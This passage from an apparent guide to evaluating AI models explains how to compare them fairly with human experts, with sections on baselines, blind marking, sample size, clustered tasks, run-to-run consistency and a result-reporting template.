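The average also doesn't show how good the best people are. Suppose ten historians score 41, 48, 52, 55, 58, 61, 65, 68, 74 and 78, and a model scores 62. The model beats the average of 60, but four historians score higher, one of them by 16 points. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which would be 60% here. But with only ten historians, the true percentage could be from about 30% to 80%. The percentage also depends on who is in the group, as GPT-4's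 bar-exam percentile did.

### Giving people and models the same task

Burnell and colleagues say that people should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the model. Otherwise the comparison may reflect how the tester set the task. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) makes this point by distinguishing performance (what someone does on a test) from competence (what they are able to do). If the model's prompt lists the points to cover and the historians' prompt doesn't, the historians will seem less competent than they are.

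Experts' scores also depend on their time and pay. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and how they were paid, for example hourly with a performance bonus. A flat fee per task would reward historians for finishing quickly. To check whether the time limit is too short, testers could collect a draft after an hour and a final answer after three. If scores rise a lot between the two, the historians might have done better with more time.

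Human baselines are expensive. If 20 historians each do 20 tasks, and each task takes three hours at $80 an hour, the total is $96,000. Many testers will therefore give the experts only some of the tasks. They should choose those tasks at random and compare the experts' scores with the model's score on the same tasks.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, has a small baseline of this kind. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and neither had written it. They could question the same simulated business user as the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers scored their work the same way. The model did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks.

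That result is weaker evidence of a human lead than it seems. The researchers compared each person's single attempt with the average of three attempts by the model. If the people and the model were equally good and their scores varied in the same way, the better of two people would still beat that average about 70% of the time. However, the researchers averaged only successful builds, which favours the model.

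The participants could also use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the same Opus 4.8, so their scores measure what people can do with AI help. This is a sensible baseline for an employer whose staff already use AI, but it doesn't show whether the model matches an unaided expert. A history test could report scores for historians alone, historians with the model, and the model alone. To get unaided answers, testers may have to supervise the historians or record their screens, since a participant could easily ask a chatbot for help.

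Markers shouldn't know which answers came from historians. Even with names removed, they could tell the answers apart if every model answer had headings and every historian's answer had typing errors. Testers can set one format and length for everyone, correct the spelling, and mix the answers. They can then ask the markers to guess whether a historian or a model wrote each answer. If the markers are right much more than half the time on an even mix, the marking was not really blind.

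### How many tasks a comparison needs

The tasks in a test are a sample of all the tasks that its designers could have set, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For independent pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. A model that scores 60% on 100 tasks has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so on 400 tasks it is about 5 points.

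Comparing two models takes more tasks still. The number needed to detect a difference *d* is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*d*²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The correlation *r* measures how much the two models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If each model does a separate set, *r* is zero, and detecting a 5-point difference around a score of 60% takes about 1,500 tasks per model. If both do the same tasks and their results correlate at 0.6, about 600 are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing models task by task whenever possible. Historians and models can also do the same tasks, although they may fail different ones.

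Few research-level tests are this large. The public Research part of FrontierScience has 60 tasks. If two models scoring around 60% answered the same set of 60 pass-or-fail tasks, with the same correlation, their scores would have to differ by about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, about two pairs would still look significantly different at the usual 5% level. The model-comparison software package *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the results of every pair, not just those a researcher wants to report.

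### Tasks that come in groups

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but history tasks often come in groups. If ten tasks use letters from the same archive, a model that struggles with the handwriting or the local place names may fail most of them. The number of independent tasks that would carry the same information is:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 400 tasks in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of tasks is 400/2.8, or about 143. The margin of error on a score of 60% then grows from 5 percentage points to 8. Adding tasks from new archives would reduce this margin much more than adding tasks from the same archives.

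The effect can be larger. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark that asks many questions about each passage. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If results within each of the 12 projects behind APEX-Agents' original 160 law tasks also correlated at 0.2, those tasks would carry about as much information as 46 independent ones.

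Errors like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A published margin of error of 4 points should then be about 7 to 10 points.

Even a correct margin of error covers only tasks similar to those in the test. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The margin is wider for the larger population, and on GPQA Diamond two models could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on that population. If all 400 tasks use English parish records, neither margin applies to Ottoman court registers.

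### Whether the model succeeds every time

A model can answer the same question well on one run and badly on another. A single run of a test doesn't show how often this happens, because different patterns can produce the same score. For example, two models could each average 60% over five runs, where Model A passes the same 60% of tasks every time while Model B has a 60% chance of passing any task on any run.

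| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 60% | 99% |

A historian could rely on Model A for the kinds of task it passes, once someone has identified them. Model B is useful only if someone can recognise its good answers. Real models show milder versions of both patterns. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on individual questions were more consistent from run to run for the table puzzles than for the logic puzzles.

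*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single run. The same five averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs. The best score on that measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

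A model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual average is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. The top five models can sometimes do even these tasks, since they passed every family when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for success in any of the four runs.

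The rates probably don't carry over to expert work. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so troublesome prompts are more common in the benchmark than in everyday use. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Letting models reason for longer helped much more with text and symbols than with images. Models might therefore make fewer lapses of this kind on a test that uses typed letters, but research tasks are much harder and give a model more chances to go wrong.

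Testers can still apply the method to research tasks by running each one several times, writing close variants of it, and reporting how often the model passes all of them. The letters about the burning mill would work well for this, because details such as names can change without affecting the right answer.

On research tasks, the grader can be inconsistent too. JHealthBench-L's grader changed 7.3% of its verdicts on re-marking. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a rubric of ten criteria would get the same ten verdicts less than half the time. Testers should mark some answers twice so that they don't blame the model for the grader's inconsistency. They should also give some historians a second version of a task a few weeks later, since people aren't perfectly consistent either.

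Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. For example, GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. When two models are compared on that many shared questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7, under Miller's assumptions about how difficulty varies. (Miller's own figures, 13.2 and 7.5, are slightly too high because of an arithmetic error.) A tester who treats five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks will report too small a margin of error.

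### A template for reporting a result

Published scores often lack the details that readers need to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or the model's settings. When more than one organisation reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

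A short template would cover most of what a reader needs. Here it is for an invented test of source criticism.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Skill | Source criticism: judging how strongly a letter supports a claim |
| Field | English local history, 1600–1700, with ten tasks from each of 40 archives |
| Conditions | Typed letter and catalogue note supplied, no search, answers of up to 200 words, blind marking by historians |
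| Score | 60% in one run; 41% of tasks passed in all five runs |
| Baseline | 68%, from 20 historians of the period who did 20 tasks each, with 45 minutes per task and hourly pay plus a bonus |
| Margin | ±8 points on the model's score; historians ahead by 8 points, ±9 |
| Date and models | November 2026, Model X, with its exact version and settings |

The margins of error account for tasks being grouped by archive, and the margin on the difference also accounts for variation among the historians. The result supports this claim: "In November 2026, Model X passed 60% of tasks that required judging seventeenth-century English letters supplied to it, and historians of the period passed 68%. The test was too small to show whether the model or the historians are better at such tasks."

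The result does not support the claim that "Model X has reached the level of professional historians," because the historians' true lead could be as large as 17 points. A test can fail to find a significant difference even when one exists. To show that the model matches historians, the tester would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and then run a test large enough to rule out anything bigger. Even a tie would cover only one part of a historian's job, because the tasks did not include finding the letters or weighing them against other historians' accounts.

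Model X passed 41% of the tasks in all five runs, and the historians failed almost a third of theirs, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that AI can't do source criticism.
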